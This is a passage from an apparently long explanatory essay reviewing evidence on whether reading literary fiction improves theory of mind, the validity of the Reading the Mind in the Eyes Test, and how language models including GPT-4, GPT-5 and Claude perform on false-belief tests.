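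This casts doubt on Kidd and Castano's explanation of the failed replications. If non-readers were hiding a real effect, a stricter rule for excluding them should have made the advantage larger, but the advantage disappeared.

Careless participants could explain why. The popular stories were longer, averaging about 6,800 words to the literary stories' 4,700, and people enjoyed them less, so more of their readers may have skipped pages. People who skip pages probably also hurry through 36 photographs of eyes. The lenient rule would keep many of them, which would lower the popular fiction group's average score even if neither kind of story affected theory of mind.

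The reading times fit this explanation. Under the lenient rule, literary readers averaged 263 seconds a page and the others 226, and slower readers scored slightly higher on the Eyes Test (a correlation of 0.17). Under the strict rule, the differences in reading time and scores both disappeared. But when van Kuijk and colleagues kept the lenient rule and adjusted for average reading time, the literary readers' advantage hardly changed. This result is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because an average can hide skipped pages, as in the example above.

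Van Kuijk and colleagues also let participants choose a task instead of assigning stories at random. The six tasks had the same title and description, so participants didn't know which story they were choosing. The groups were similar in age, sex, education and reading history, but they may have differed in other ways. The strict rule also leaves fewer people, which makes a real difference harder to detect, so the strict analysis doesn't prove that literary fiction has no effect. But a result that depends on this choice of rule is poor evidence of an effect.

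Van Kuijk and colleagues then combined their result under the lenient rule with the published comparisons of literary and popular fiction on the Eyes Test.

| Experiments | Literary | Popular | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd and Castano (2013), experiments 3 to 5 | 26.13 | 24.50 | 1.63 | 0.75 to 2.51 |
| Panero and colleagues, all three groups | 26.24 | 26.05 | 0.19 | −0.99 to 1.37 |
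| Samur and colleagues, experiments 2, 3b and 4 | 27.33 | 27.43 | −0.10 | −0.98 to 0.78 |
| Van Kuijk and colleagues | 27.62 | 26.26 | 1.36 | 0.50 to 2.22 |

The combined difference was 0.79 points, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 1.66, so it was not quite significant. Chance would not explain about 70 percent of the variation between the results, which makes the average hard to interpret. The average would probably have been lower if van Kuijk and colleagues had used the strict rule for their own data.

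### Matched topics and whole books

Another flaw in most of these experiments is that their fiction is about people and their nonfiction usually isn't, so a benefit could come from reading about people, real or invented. Mar proposed a theory along these lines in 2018, arguing that the form of a story matters more than whether it is true, and that readers benefit only after frequent reading over a long period.

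Wimmer and colleagues designed their 2022 experiments to separate the effect of fiction from the effect of stories. In the first, which they preregistered, each participant read an excerpt of about 6,000 words from one of three books about grief: Susan Hill's novel about a widow, *In the Springtime of the Year*; Joan Didion's memoir of her husband's death, *The Year of Magical Thinking*; or a textbook for grief counsellors. The 340 people who remained after exclusions answered 69 percent of the Eyes Test correctly after the novel, 71 percent after the memoir and 67 percent after the textbook, and these differences were not significant. The groups also did about equally well at explaining the behaviour of animated triangles that moved as if they had intentions.

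One excerpt may be too little to have an effect, so the second experiment used whole books. Wimmer and colleagues randomly assigned 152 students to read a novel, a true story or a textbook on grief, friendship or immigration within a week. The students took half of the Eyes Test before reading and the other half afterwards. No group improved. Scores went from 75 to 74 percent for the novel readers, from 75 to 72 for the readers of true stories and from 73 to 71 for the textbook readers.

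This is weaker evidence than the first experiment. Many students dropped out or read nothing, which left 40, 36 and 28 in the three groups. Those groups were too small to detect a small effect. The analysis also included students who had read only part of their book.

An earlier experiment with whole books had a more positive result. Pino and Mazza (2016) compared literary fiction, science fiction and nonfiction. According to Wimmer and colleagues, the literary group did better afterwards on a false-belief test and a test with photographs of faces, but not on any measure of empathy. The study used about nine measures, so one or two differences could have arisen by chance.

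Schwerin and colleagues tried to match literary and popular fiction in the same way. They gave 744 adults one of two short stories on the same topic, in the reader's native or second language. The literary story did not lead to higher mentalizing scores or self-reported empathy than the popular one, and the language made no significant difference. To the researchers' surprise, readers of the popular story reported more influence on their attitudes and more reflection than readers of the literary one.

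The study used only one story of each kind, so the result may depend on the particular stories. The ratings also suggest that "literary" may be the wrong category. Kidd and Castano's theory is about stories that make readers think hard about characters, and a popular story can do that too.

### The average effect of one text

Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) combined 14 experiments on reading fiction in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. They found an average benefit of g = 0.15 for social cognition, which covers both theory of mind and empathy. The usual measure for experiments like these, g is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

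A 2024 meta-analysis by Wimmer and colleagues included 70 experiments with about 11,000 participants. Reading fiction had an average benefit of 0.14 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.21) across all the cognitive outcomes measured, including factual knowledge and moral judgement. The benefit was 0.15 for mentalizing and 0.16 for empathy, and Wimmer and colleagues counted the Eyes Test as a measure of empathy. The benefit was not significant for any other outcome.

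A benefit of 0.14 standard deviations is small. On the Eyes Test, where the standard deviation is about 4.5 points, it would be about 0.6 of a point out of 36. A randomly chosen person who had read fiction would outscore one who hadn't about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if reading had no effect.

An experiment would need roughly 800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, and none of the replications was that large. Most of them could easily have missed an effect that small, so the failed replications are compatible with the positive average. They are still good evidence against an effect as large as the one Kidd and Castano first reported.

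It is less clear that fiction causes this small benefit. In Wimmer and colleagues' meta-analysis, reading fiction had an advantage of 0.23 over reading nothing but only 0.10 over reading nonfiction, so some of the benefit seems to come from reading anything. The advantage over watching fiction was larger, at 0.31, but was based on very few results.

Unpublished experiments are another reason for doubt. The average effect was 0.18 in published experiments and 0.04 in unpublished ones, and the unpublished average was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two averages narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). If researchers tend not to publish experiments that find no effect, the published average is too high.

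Other checks were more reassuring. Small published experiments did not report significantly larger effects than big ones. A p-curve analysis of the published work also found many very small p-values, unlike the analysis of Kidd and Castano's experiments. But as Wimmer and colleagues point out, a p-curve can't detect unpublished results. This one also combined all the cognitive outcomes, so it doesn't show that the evidence for theory of mind is sound.

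If reading worked as practice, longer texts should help more. Wimmer and colleagues found no relation between the length of the text and the size of the benefit, which fits priming better than practice. But most of the texts had between 1,500 and 6,000 words, a narrow range compared with how much an enthusiastic reader reads in a year.

Like many of the researchers, I interpret these numbers cautiously. A single text probably raises scores slightly on average, and the cause could be fiction, stories in general, reading of any kind or selective publication. Some researchers suspect that literary texts affect how people process words rather than how they think about minds.

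### A lifetime of reading

The evidence on years of reading is more consistent. Mumper and Gerrig (2017) combined 30 studies and found that people who had read more fiction scored higher on mentalizing, with an average correlation of 0.21. The correlation with empathy was only 0.07. Reading nonfiction had a correlation of 0.09 with mentalizing and 0.05 with empathy. Panero and colleagues and Samur and colleagues also found that people more familiar with fiction scored higher, even though their experiments found no effect of reading a single text.

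In their second meta-analysis, Wimmer and colleagues combined 114 studies and found an average correlation of 0.16 between lifetime fiction reading and cognitive abilities of all kinds, compared with 0.09 for nonfiction. The table shows how much the result varies by ability.

| Ability | Benefit of one text (g) | Correlation with lifetime fiction reading (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal ability | Not included | 0.43 |
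| General cognitive ability | Not included | 0.26 |
| Empathy, including the Eyes Test | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Mentalizing | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Moral cognition | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |

The squares of these correlations show that lifetime reading shares about 18 percent of its variation with verbal ability and less than 1 percent with mentalizing. Mumper and Gerrig reported a higher figure for mentalizing, but the two figures are hard to compare because researchers usually count the Eyes Test as a test of mentalizing, whereas Wimmer and colleagues counted it as a test of empathy.

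Verbal ability could account for the whole correlation between reading and mentalizing. People with good verbal skills may read more because they find it easy, and score higher on mentalizing tests because the tests use words. Suppose verbal ability correlates 0.25 with mentalizing scores, a modest hypothetical figure. If reading and mentalizing were connected only through verbal ability, we would expect them to correlate at 0.43 × 0.25, or about 0.11, slightly more than the 0.09 that Wimmer and colleagues found.

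The direction of cause is also uncertain. Panero and colleagues thought that a lifetime of reading might gradually strengthen theory of mind, and that people who are already good at understanding others might be drawn to fiction. Kidd, Castano and their colleagues reported that theory of mind scores correlate with familiarity with literary authors but not with popular ones. This fits their theory, but people who know literary authors may also differ in education or verbal ability.

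Following the same people for years can help establish which comes first. Lenhart and colleagues (2023) did this with a representative sample of German adolescents. As Schwerin and colleagues report, adolescents who read modern classics later behaved more prosocially and were better adjusted socially, while leisure reading in general predicted neither outcome. But nobody assigned the books at random, and the outcomes were social behaviour and adjustment, not theory of mind.

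## What the tests in the fiction studies measure

Most of the experiments on literary fiction used the Eyes Test, and several added the Yoni task. If these tests don't measure theory of mind, even an effect that replicated every time would not show that fiction improves it. Researchers have studied the validity of the Eyes Test at length, and many of their findings are unfavourable. They know much less about the Yoni task, particularly whether it can detect differences between healthy adults.

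Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) explain in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* that Baron-Cohen's team designed the Eyes Test to measure only the first stage of attributing a mental state, which is identifying what state someone is in. The second stage is working out the content of that state. A test-taker can pick "worried" without knowing what the person is worried about.

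### How the Eyes Test got its answers

The photographs in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test came from magazines, and nobody knows what the people in them were thinking. The test's creators wrote the answer choices. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the creators settled on the correct answers. After trials with small groups, they gave 40 items to 225 people and kept an item if at least half chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong word. Thirty-six items passed, so a "correct" answer is the one that most people in a single British study chose.

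Higgins and colleagues checked these two rules in nine existing datasets, all from English-language versions of the test given to non-clinical participants. In four of the nine, fewer than half the participants chose the intended answer on one to three items. Six of the datasets recorded which wrong word people chose, and in each of those, two to four items broke the second rule. Higgins and colleagues also cite a study in China in which more than 60 percent of participants chose one of the "wrong" words for an item and fewer than 30 percent chose the intended one. The researchers in that study changed the answer key.

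The four words also help people find the answer. In another experiment that Higgins and colleagues cite, participants saw the photographs without any words and described the mental state themselves. Fewer than 10 percent of their descriptions meant roughly the same as the official answer, and only about 40 percent matched it in being positive, negative or neutral. So people who take the normal test probably compare the four words with the picture and rule some out, rather than seeing "despondent" in the eyes alone. This is easier for someone who knows all four words. *A multi site psychometric evaluation* (2026) found that scores were related to how familiar people were with the words. In a quarter of the items, people rated a wrong word about as good a description of the picture as the official answer.

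### Thirty-six items and one score

Researchers add up the 36 answers and treat the total as a measure of one ability. If one ability largely determined the answers, someone who got one item right would be more likely to get the others right, and the items would correlate. In Olderbak and colleagues' sample of 484 Americans, the average correlation between two items was only 0.08. The correlation was low even between items with the same answer: 0.08 for the two photographs whose answer is "cautious" and 0.16 for the two whose answer is "preoccupied". A factor model with a single ability explained on average 9 percent of the variation in an item.

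Higgins and colleagues tested the same single-ability model on their nine samples, which ranged from 558 to 9,267 people. The model scored between 0.46 and 0.86 on a common index of fit, which measures how much better a model fits than the assumption that the items are unrelated. Researchers usually want this index to exceed 0.95. A model with separate abilities for positive, negative and neutral expressions did only slightly better, and the researchers searched for other structures but found none that held up across samples. Two other indices looked acceptable in most samples, but they tend to look good whenever items correlate weakly.

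A test can still seem reliable when its items have so little in common. The usual estimate of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the average correlation between items, r, and on the number of items, k. In its simplest form:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The Eyes Test has 36 items with an average correlation of 0.08, which gives a reliability of 2.88 / 3.80, or 0.76. The conventional minimum is 0.70. Ten items with the same average correlation would reach only 0.47, so much of the test's reliability comes from its length.

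Even so, the test is often not reliable enough. Alpha was below 0.70 in three of Higgins and colleagues' nine samples, between 0.70 and 0.73 in four, and 0.85 in two. Two of the nine samples came from researchers in the dispute over fiction. Alpha was 0.85 in the data from Panero and colleagues' replication, but 0.55 in a 2017 study of reading habits by Kidd and Castano, which means that nearly half the variation in scores was random error. Kidd and Castano recruited people through a link in a *New York Times* article, and those readers may have been unusually similar in ability, which would lower the test's reliability.

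In 2024 Higgins led a review of 1,461 studies that had used the test. Only 37 percent reported any of six kinds of evidence about validity or reliability, and 13 studies examined whether the items fitted a structure. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026) gives the review's figures for reliability. Estimates of alpha ranged from 0.17 to 0.96, and 57.9 percent were below 0.70. For two other methods of estimating reliability, 61.1 and 55.6 percent of values were below 0.70.

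### Emotions and words

Low reliability makes a real effect harder to detect, but it doesn't show what the test measures. To find that out, researchers look at what the scores correlate with. Olderbak and colleagues gave their participants a test of recognising emotions in whole faces, two questionnaires on which people rated their own cognitive empathy, and a vocabulary test in which they picked synonyms. They also used a computer search to find a ten-item version of the Eyes Test whose items did fit a single ability, and gave it to a second sample of 210 people. The correlations in the table are corrected for random error as far as the statistical model allows.

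| Correlation with | Full test | Ten items, first sample | Ten items, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Self-rated cognitive empathy (two questionnaires) | 0.11 and 0.21 | 0.15 and 0.21 | 0.25 and 0.56 |

Olderbak and colleagues warn against interpreting the first column, because a single ability explains scores on the full test so poorly. The ten-item version doesn't have that problem, and it shows the same pattern. A test of reading faces should correlate more strongly with another test of reading faces than with a synonym test, but in both samples the correlation with the synonym test was stronger. Squaring the correlations suggests that vocabulary accounts for 24 to 38 percent of the reliable variation in the short test, compared with 8 to 12 percent for emotion recognition.

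The single-ability model of the full test also suggests that vocabulary is part of what the items share. The item whose answer is "despondent" was most closely tied to the common ability, followed by "pensive", one of the two "interested" items and "contemplative". "Flirtatious" and "confident", which almost every adult knows, had the weakest ties. This evidence is only tentative, because an item's difficulty also depends on its three wrong words.

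A correlation with vocabulary doesn't rule out that a test measures theory of mind, since vocabulary and theory of mind may develop together. Olderbak and colleagues cite a study that followed children over time and found that language ability predicted later theory of mind, but not the reverse. A good test of theory of mind might therefore correlate somewhat with vocabulary. It is harder to explain why such a test would correlate so much less with recognising emotions.

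Oakley and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the Eyes Test measures emotion recognition rather than theory of mind. Scores on the test also correlate with vocabulary, which complicates their conclusion but does not make the test a measure of theory of mind, because neither recognising an expression nor knowing a rare word requires reasoning about beliefs.

### The case for the Eyes Test

Murphy and Hall defended the test in 2024. *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes …* (2025), the review team's reply, sets out Murphy and Hall's two objections. They argued that the review confused poor reporting with poor validity, and that it gave too much weight to the test's internal structure and too little to how its scores relate to other things. The first objection is partly right, since a study that reports no evidence of validity is not evidence against the test. But it doesn't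 explain why most of the reliability figures researchers did report were too low.

The evidence from outside the test is more favourable. In *Test-retest reliability of the 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes' test*, Fernández-Abascal, Cabello and colleagues, including Baron-Cohen, (2013) gave a Spanish version to 358 psychology students twice, a year apart. The average was 27.2 out of 36 both times, and the agreement between people's first and second scores was 0.63, where 1 is perfect. So the test measures something that lasts, but this doesn't show what that is, because vocabulary lasts too. Individual scores still moved a good deal, and 95 percent of changes should fall within about six points in either direction. The supposed benefit of a literary story was about one and a half points, which could show up only in the averages of large groups.

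Defenders of the Eyes Test most often cite group differences as evidence. Olderbak and colleagues report that in the study that introduced the current version, autistic adults averaged 21.9 and the comparison groups between 26.2 and 30.9. Mayn and Demberg count 151 studies in the review that used a difference between autistic and other adults to support the test's validity, and 29 that did the same with schizophrenia. But a group can score lower for many reasons, including trouble recognising emotions. The argument is also partly circular, because it assumes that autistic adults have poorer theory of mind, and some of the evidence for that comes from the Eyes Test itself. *It’s past time to stop using the Reading the Mind …*, an article in The Transmitter by researchers who worked on the review, argues that doubts about the tests also cast doubt on the supposed deficit.

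The best evidence for the Eyes Test is its correlation with the Short Story Task, which has a different format. In that task, people read Ernest Hemingway's "The End of Something" and answer eight open questions about the characters' mental states, such as why Marjorie takes the boat and leaves. Mayn and Demberg gave both tests to 167 adults and found a correlation of 0.28. They cite an earlier study by Dodell-Feder and colleagues that found 0.49. Previous estimates of the Short Story Task's reliability range from 0.54 to 0.63. If its reliability in Mayn and Demberg's study was 0.60, and the Eyes Test's was 0.68, their correlation of 0.28 would be about 0.44 without random error.

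The correlation of 0.44 is real support, although vocabulary may explain some of it. Reading Hemingway and writing about him also takes verbal skill, and two of three earlier studies found that people with higher verbal intelligence did better on the Short Story Task. If vocabulary correlated 0.50 with that task and 0.54 with the Eyes Test, vocabulary alone would produce a correlation of 0.27 between the two tests, more than half of the 0.44. The rest could come from theory of mind.

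Mayn and Demberg also had people play a game that requires reasoning about a speaker. The player sees three shapes, for instance a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle, and a one-word message from an earlier participant, who could say "triangle" but not "square". If the message is "red", the sender probably meant the square, since "triangle" would have picked out the triangle. People who scored higher on a combined measure of the two theory of mind tests did better at the game. When Mayn and Demberg analysed the tests separately, Short Story scores still helped predict performance, but Eyes Test scores did not. We would expect this result if the Eyes Test measured emotion recognition, because the game involves reasoning about intentions and hardly about feelings.

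### The Eyes Test, the Yoni task and authors' names

Van Kuijk and colleagues gave the same 393 people the Eyes Test, the Yoni task and the Author Recognition Test, so we can check whether the Eyes Test correlates more strongly with another theory of mind test or with knowledge of authors. The Eyes Test had a reliability of 0.68 in their data. The last column below gives each correlation corrected for random error.

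| Measure | Reliability | Correlation with Eyes Test | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoni, thoughts, first-order | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Yoni, thoughts, second-order | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Yoni, feelings, first-order | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Yoni, feelings, second-order | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Author recognition | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

For author recognition, for example, the correction is 0.28 / √(0.68 × 0.97) = 0.34.

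After correction for random error, the Eyes Test correlates about as strongly with the Yoni scales (0.38 on average) as with recognising the names of writers (0.34). Before correction, it correlates more strongly with recognising writers than with any of the Yoni scales, even though the Yoni test supposedly measures the same ability as the Eyes Test. This is because random error lowers correlations, and the Yoni scales contain a great deal of it while the author checklist contains almost none. The corrected comparison doesn't depend on the reliability of the Eyes Test, because changing that number would raise or lower all five corrected figures in the same proportion.

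So these data don't show that the Eyes Test is closer to a test of literary knowledge than to a test of theory of mind, or that it is a good test of theory of mind. Two measures of one ability should agree more with each other than with a test of literary knowledge, but here the agreement is about equal. With fewer than 400 people, each corrected figure could also easily be wrong by 0.1 or more.

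People averaged between 11.5 and 11.9 out of 12 on the Yoni task's first-order scales, so their few errors may be slips of attention. The two scales correlated 0.49 with each other, and correcting for their reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.37 gives 1.14, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Either the reliability estimates are too low or the same lapses of attention affected both scales. In both cases, the corrected first-order figures in the table may be too high.

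The second-order scales are a better guide, since people averaged about 10 out of 12 on them. Their corrected correlations with the Eyes Test are 0.32 and 0.42, and the figure for author recognition falls between the two. Inattention probably doesn't explain all of this overlap, because the Yoni task's comparison items, which require no thought about minds, correlated only 0.08 with the Eyes Test. The tests may therefore partly measure a shared ability to understand other people, though the evidence for this is thin.

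Van Kuijk and colleagues suggest that unreliable tests may be one reason the experiments on fiction disagreed. Random error makes each experiment's result less precise, but their meta-analysis allowed for that, and the results still varied more than chance would predict. Differences in who took part, or in which participants the researchers excluded, seem more likely causes.

### From mentalizing to empathy

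Two meta-analyses of the fiction experiments classified the Eyes Test differently. In 2018, Dodell-Feder and Tamir treated scores on its 36 photographs as evidence about mentalizing, as most researchers do. In 2024, Wimmer and colleagues treated them as evidence about empathy, citing Oakley and colleagues' evidence that the test measures emotion recognition, which psychologists commonly regard as a component of empathy.

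This makes little difference for the experiments, because the average benefits for empathy and mentalizing were almost identical. It may matter more for lifetime reading. If Mumper and Gerrig classified the Eyes Test in the usual way, moving it to the other category could help explain why Wimmer and colleagues found a lower correlation with mentalizing and a slightly higher one with empathy. The later analysis also included many more studies, so the change of category may explain only part of the difference.

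Wimmer and colleagues' empathy category includes the Eyes Test, questionnaires on which people rate their own concern for others, and recordings of people's pupils while they watch sad videos. An average over such different measures is hard to interpret as the effect of reading on any one ability.

The change of category also affects Kidd and Castano's original evidence. The whole-face photographs in their second experiment came from the test that Olderbak and colleagues later used to measure emotion recognition. If the Eyes Test measures emotion recognition too, only the Yoni results in the other three experiments concern theory of mind in a stricter sense. Kidd and Castano could reply that understanding feelings is part of theory of mind, and that their hypothesis was specifically about feelings. But when van Kuijk and colleagues repeated the fifth experiment, the literary readers did significantly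 better only on the Yoni items about thoughts.

### How vocabulary could link reading and scores

People who have read more fiction score higher on the Eyes Test, and vocabulary could explain much of this link. In Wimmer and colleagues' meta-analysis, lifetime fiction reading correlated 0.43 with verbal ability. In Olderbak and colleagues' data, vocabulary correlated 0.54 with the full Eyes Test. If vocabulary were the only connection between reading and Eyes Test scores, we would expect them to correlate at about 0.23 (0.43 × 0.54). That is about two-thirds of the corrected correlation of 0.34 in van Kuijk and colleagues' data. With the ten-item test instead of the full one, the expected correlation is between 0.21 and 0.27.

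These are rough estimates, since the numbers come from different people and tests. Random error in the vocabulary tests has probably lowered the 0.43, so the real share could be larger. To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure reading, vocabulary and Eyes Test scores in the same people and check whether reading still predicts Eyes Test scores among those with equal vocabularies.

Vocabulary could explain the link between reading fiction and Eyes Test scores in two ways. People with large vocabularies may read more novels, in which case reading has no effect on the scores. Or novels may teach people words like "despondent" and "pensive", which are both answers in the test. Reading would then raise scores by teaching vocabulary, as studying a dictionary would.

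The Yoni task is a useful check because it requires little language. If vocabulary explains the link, Yoni scores should be less related to reading than Eyes Test scores are. In van Kuijk and colleagues' data, Yoni scores correlated 0.04 to 0.18 with author recognition, or 0.07 to 0.28 after correction for random error, still below the 0.34 for the Eyes Test. The ceiling on the first-order items could also have kept these correlations low, so the result supports the vocabulary explanation without proving it.

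Vocabulary is a poorer explanation for the small average benefit of a single text. Random assignment should make the groups' vocabularies about equal, and one short story teaches few new words. Van Kuijk and colleagues speculate instead that literary prose may make people pay closer attention to word meanings, which would help them choose between "tentative" and "cautious" a few minutes later.

### Other theory of mind tests

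Some theory of mind tests besides the Eyes Test also agree poorly with others. Olderbak and colleagues cite several studies in which Eyes Test scores correlated with the Strange Stories or the faux pas test, and others that found no relation. The Yoni task's two second-order scales agree better, with a correlation of 0.39, or 0.70 after correction. But they use the same cartoon faces and the same kind of sentence, so part of this agreement could come from the format.

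Weak correlations are common in psychology, however. Mayn and Demberg also gave their participants two tests of logical reasoning, which correlated 0.36, and two tests of working memory, which correlated 0.30. The correlation between the Eyes Test and the Short Story Task was only slightly lower, at 0.28, and few psychologists take such figures as evidence that working memory doesn't exist. When Mayn and Demberg looked for common factors among the six tests, each pair grouped together as intended. A modest correlation between two theory of mind tests is therefore compatible with a real shared ability. But it also means that one score can't substitute for the other, and that an effect of reading on one test may not appear on another.

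The Transmitter's essay goes further and says it is far from clear that tests of theory of mind in adults measure it at all. This seems too strong for tests such as the Strange Stories, in which people have to explain a remark by what the speaker thinks or wants. Poor verbal skills can lower someone's score, but it is hard to see how anyone could do well without thinking about the speaker's mind. A high score on the Eyes Test is easier to explain in other ways.

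Theory of mind is hard to measure in healthy adults partly because they are good at it. A false-belief story makes it fairly clear what a correct answer requires, but nearly all adults answer correctly, so the story can't distinguish between them. Fernández-Abascal and colleagues explain that the first version of the Eyes Test, which had 25 photographs with two words each, similarly didn't separate the better scorers well enough. The designers added photographs, doubled the number of words for each and chose mostly words for complex mental states. These changes widened the range of adults' scores, but they also made the test depend more on knowing the words.

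## How language models score on theory of mind tests

Nearly all adults answer the Sally-Anne question correctly, and the leading language models now do too. Researchers still disagree about whether these models have theory of mind. Hu and colleagues argue that this is largely because some researchers require only that a model's answers match people's, while others also require the same kind of computation.

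### Matching answers and matching computation

Suppose someone watches Sally walk to the basket and infers that she believes the marble is there. Hu and colleagues distinguish two questions about a language model that reads about the same action and infers her mental state. The behavioural question is whether the model infers the same mental state as the person, and the computational question is whether it uses the same procedure.

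Hu and colleagues compare this with multiplication. A program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answer to 7 × 8 as a pupil who has learned to multiply. It will pass any exam that stays within the table, but it can't answer questions outside it. The program can multiply the numbers in its table if only the answers count, but not if multiplying requires the right procedure.

Which evidence matters depends on the standard. If a model only has to give the same answers as people, a high score on a broad set of questions nearly settles the issue, and an odd mistake only lowers the score slightly. If it has to reach those answers by the same computation, a high score is weak evidence because several procedures could produce it. An odd mistake may then be the most informative result, because it can reveal which procedure the model used. Hu and colleagues observe that most claims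 that models have theory of mind rely on scores, while most claims that they lack it rely on altered questions designed to expose the procedure. Both sides could be right, since a model could answer questions about standard stories as people do, but by a procedure that fails elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues prefer the computational standard, partly because nobody could write a test for every situation in which people use theory of mind. But this standard is hard to apply, because psychologists disagree about what procedure people use. Some think people reason backwards from an action, using something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Others think people imagine what they would do themselves, or attribute a mental state directly from what they see.

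*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) takes the opposite view and treats acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. Odd mistakes still matter on this view, because a model that lacks real understanding will sooner or later give a wrong answer. The two standards are therefore closer in practice than they look. A varied enough test of behaviour would expose a lookup table, but it couldn't distinguish between two procedures that both work. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that people and models may answer story tests in the same way but use different processes.

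### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started the public argument with a paper in February 2023, published in final form in 2024. He compared 11 models with earlier results for children on two kinds of false-belief task, the moved object and the misleading container. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that the models couldn't have memorised them. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children did.

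*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) describes the dilemma Kosinski drew from this result. Either the tests are valid and language models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must reconsider tests they have used for decades. Tomer Ullman, one of Hu's co-authors, replied that we can accept the tests as measures of theory of mind in people and still doubt that a machine that passes them has it. His answer is reasonable because a test can be valid for one population and not for another.

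Ullman also showed that GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, often failed when he made small changes to the stories. Shapira and colleagues then tested models on a wider range of tasks and found that the models failed on many altered items. They concluded that shallow rules of thumb could explain the models' successes. Their paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

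Other studies reported better results. According to Hu and colleagues, van Duijn and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the 11 models they tested did worse than children aged 7 to 10, but some models trained to follow instructions did better. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Street and colleagues tested beliefs about beliefs and reported that GPT-4 did better than adults at the sixth level, the highest in the test.

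### The transparent bag

Changing one detail of the misleading container test can make a model answer incorrectly. In Kosinski's version, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she can't see into. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag contained chocolate, and that she would find popcorn when she opened it. In Ullman's version, the bag is transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that she would believe the label.

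A model that follows the rule "people believe labels" and a model that works out what Sam can see will both answer "chocolate" for the first bag. For the second bag, the model following the rule will still answer "chocolate", while the other will answer "popcorn". GPT-3.5's mistake therefore looks like evidence that it followed the rule.

The mistake may have other explanations. To answer correctly, a model has to know what transparent plastic is and apply this to what Sam can see. Hu and colleagues argue that failing at this step would not show a lack of theory of mind. The altered story is also longer, which leaves more room for error, and its wording may overemphasize the label.

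Researchers could help tell these explanations apart by asking whether Sam can see what is in the bag before asking what she believes. If the model answers no, it has misunderstood that the plastic is transparent. If it answers yes but still gives "chocolate" as her belief, it has failed to connect seeing with believing, which is a central part of theory of mind. Hu and colleagues recommend controls of this kind.

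They also recommend measuring how people do, instead of assuming they always answer correctly. People did worse on Strachan and colleagues' altered stories than on the originals, so failing an altered story can't by itself show that someone lacks theory of mind. But the models did significantly worse than the people, and that difference still needs an explanation.

### Reasoning models and altered stories

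Since 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to write out intermediate steps before answering. The training rewards answers a program can check, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming. De Haan and colleagues gave theory of mind tests to four of them: GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

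The standard tests had become too easy to tell the models apart. All the models answered the first-order Sally-Anne stories correctly, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on the second-order ones. GPT-5 got full marks on the Strange Stories, and the others lost marks only on sarcasm and double bluff. In 2023, most models had done worse than children on these same tests.

De Haan and colleagues also wrote new versions of Ullman's altered stories, because models might have seen the originals in training. They scored models on seven stories, with two questions each, and gave full marks only if both the answer and the explanation were correct. In the table, 1 is a perfect score. The last column covers two stories that nearly every model failed.

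| Model | Five stories | Two hardest stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The first group includes a see-through shoe box labelled "nike shoes" but full of toys, similar to Ullman's transparent bag. GPT-5, R1 and Claude with reasoning on all got full marks on it, so recent models can solve the kind of problem that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

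In one of the two hardest stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, and the model has to say where he will look for the flower. The intended answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. The other story has the same plot, with a transparent bag of water and an aquarium. De Haan and colleagues suggest these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene.

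But the models did well on the story about the see-through shoe box. That story includes the words "you can see what is inside", while readers of the harder stories have to infer this, so de Haan and colleagues may be partly right. Alternatively, the models may be giving the usual answer to the Sally-Anne story, which the harder stories closely resemble. In the summary of its reasoning about the flower, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task". The question is also ambiguous. The story says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and a careful human reader might conclude that he will go to the chest. De Haan and colleagues gave the stories only to models, so we don't know how many people would choose the suitcase.

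Claude scored 1.00 on the five easier stories with reasoning on and 0.70 with it off. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and gives it a misleading label. Without reasoning, Claude said Jake would believe the label, but corrected itself when asked why. The correction fits their explanation, but the two scores differ by only three marks out of ten, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

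### Contamination and training on published failures

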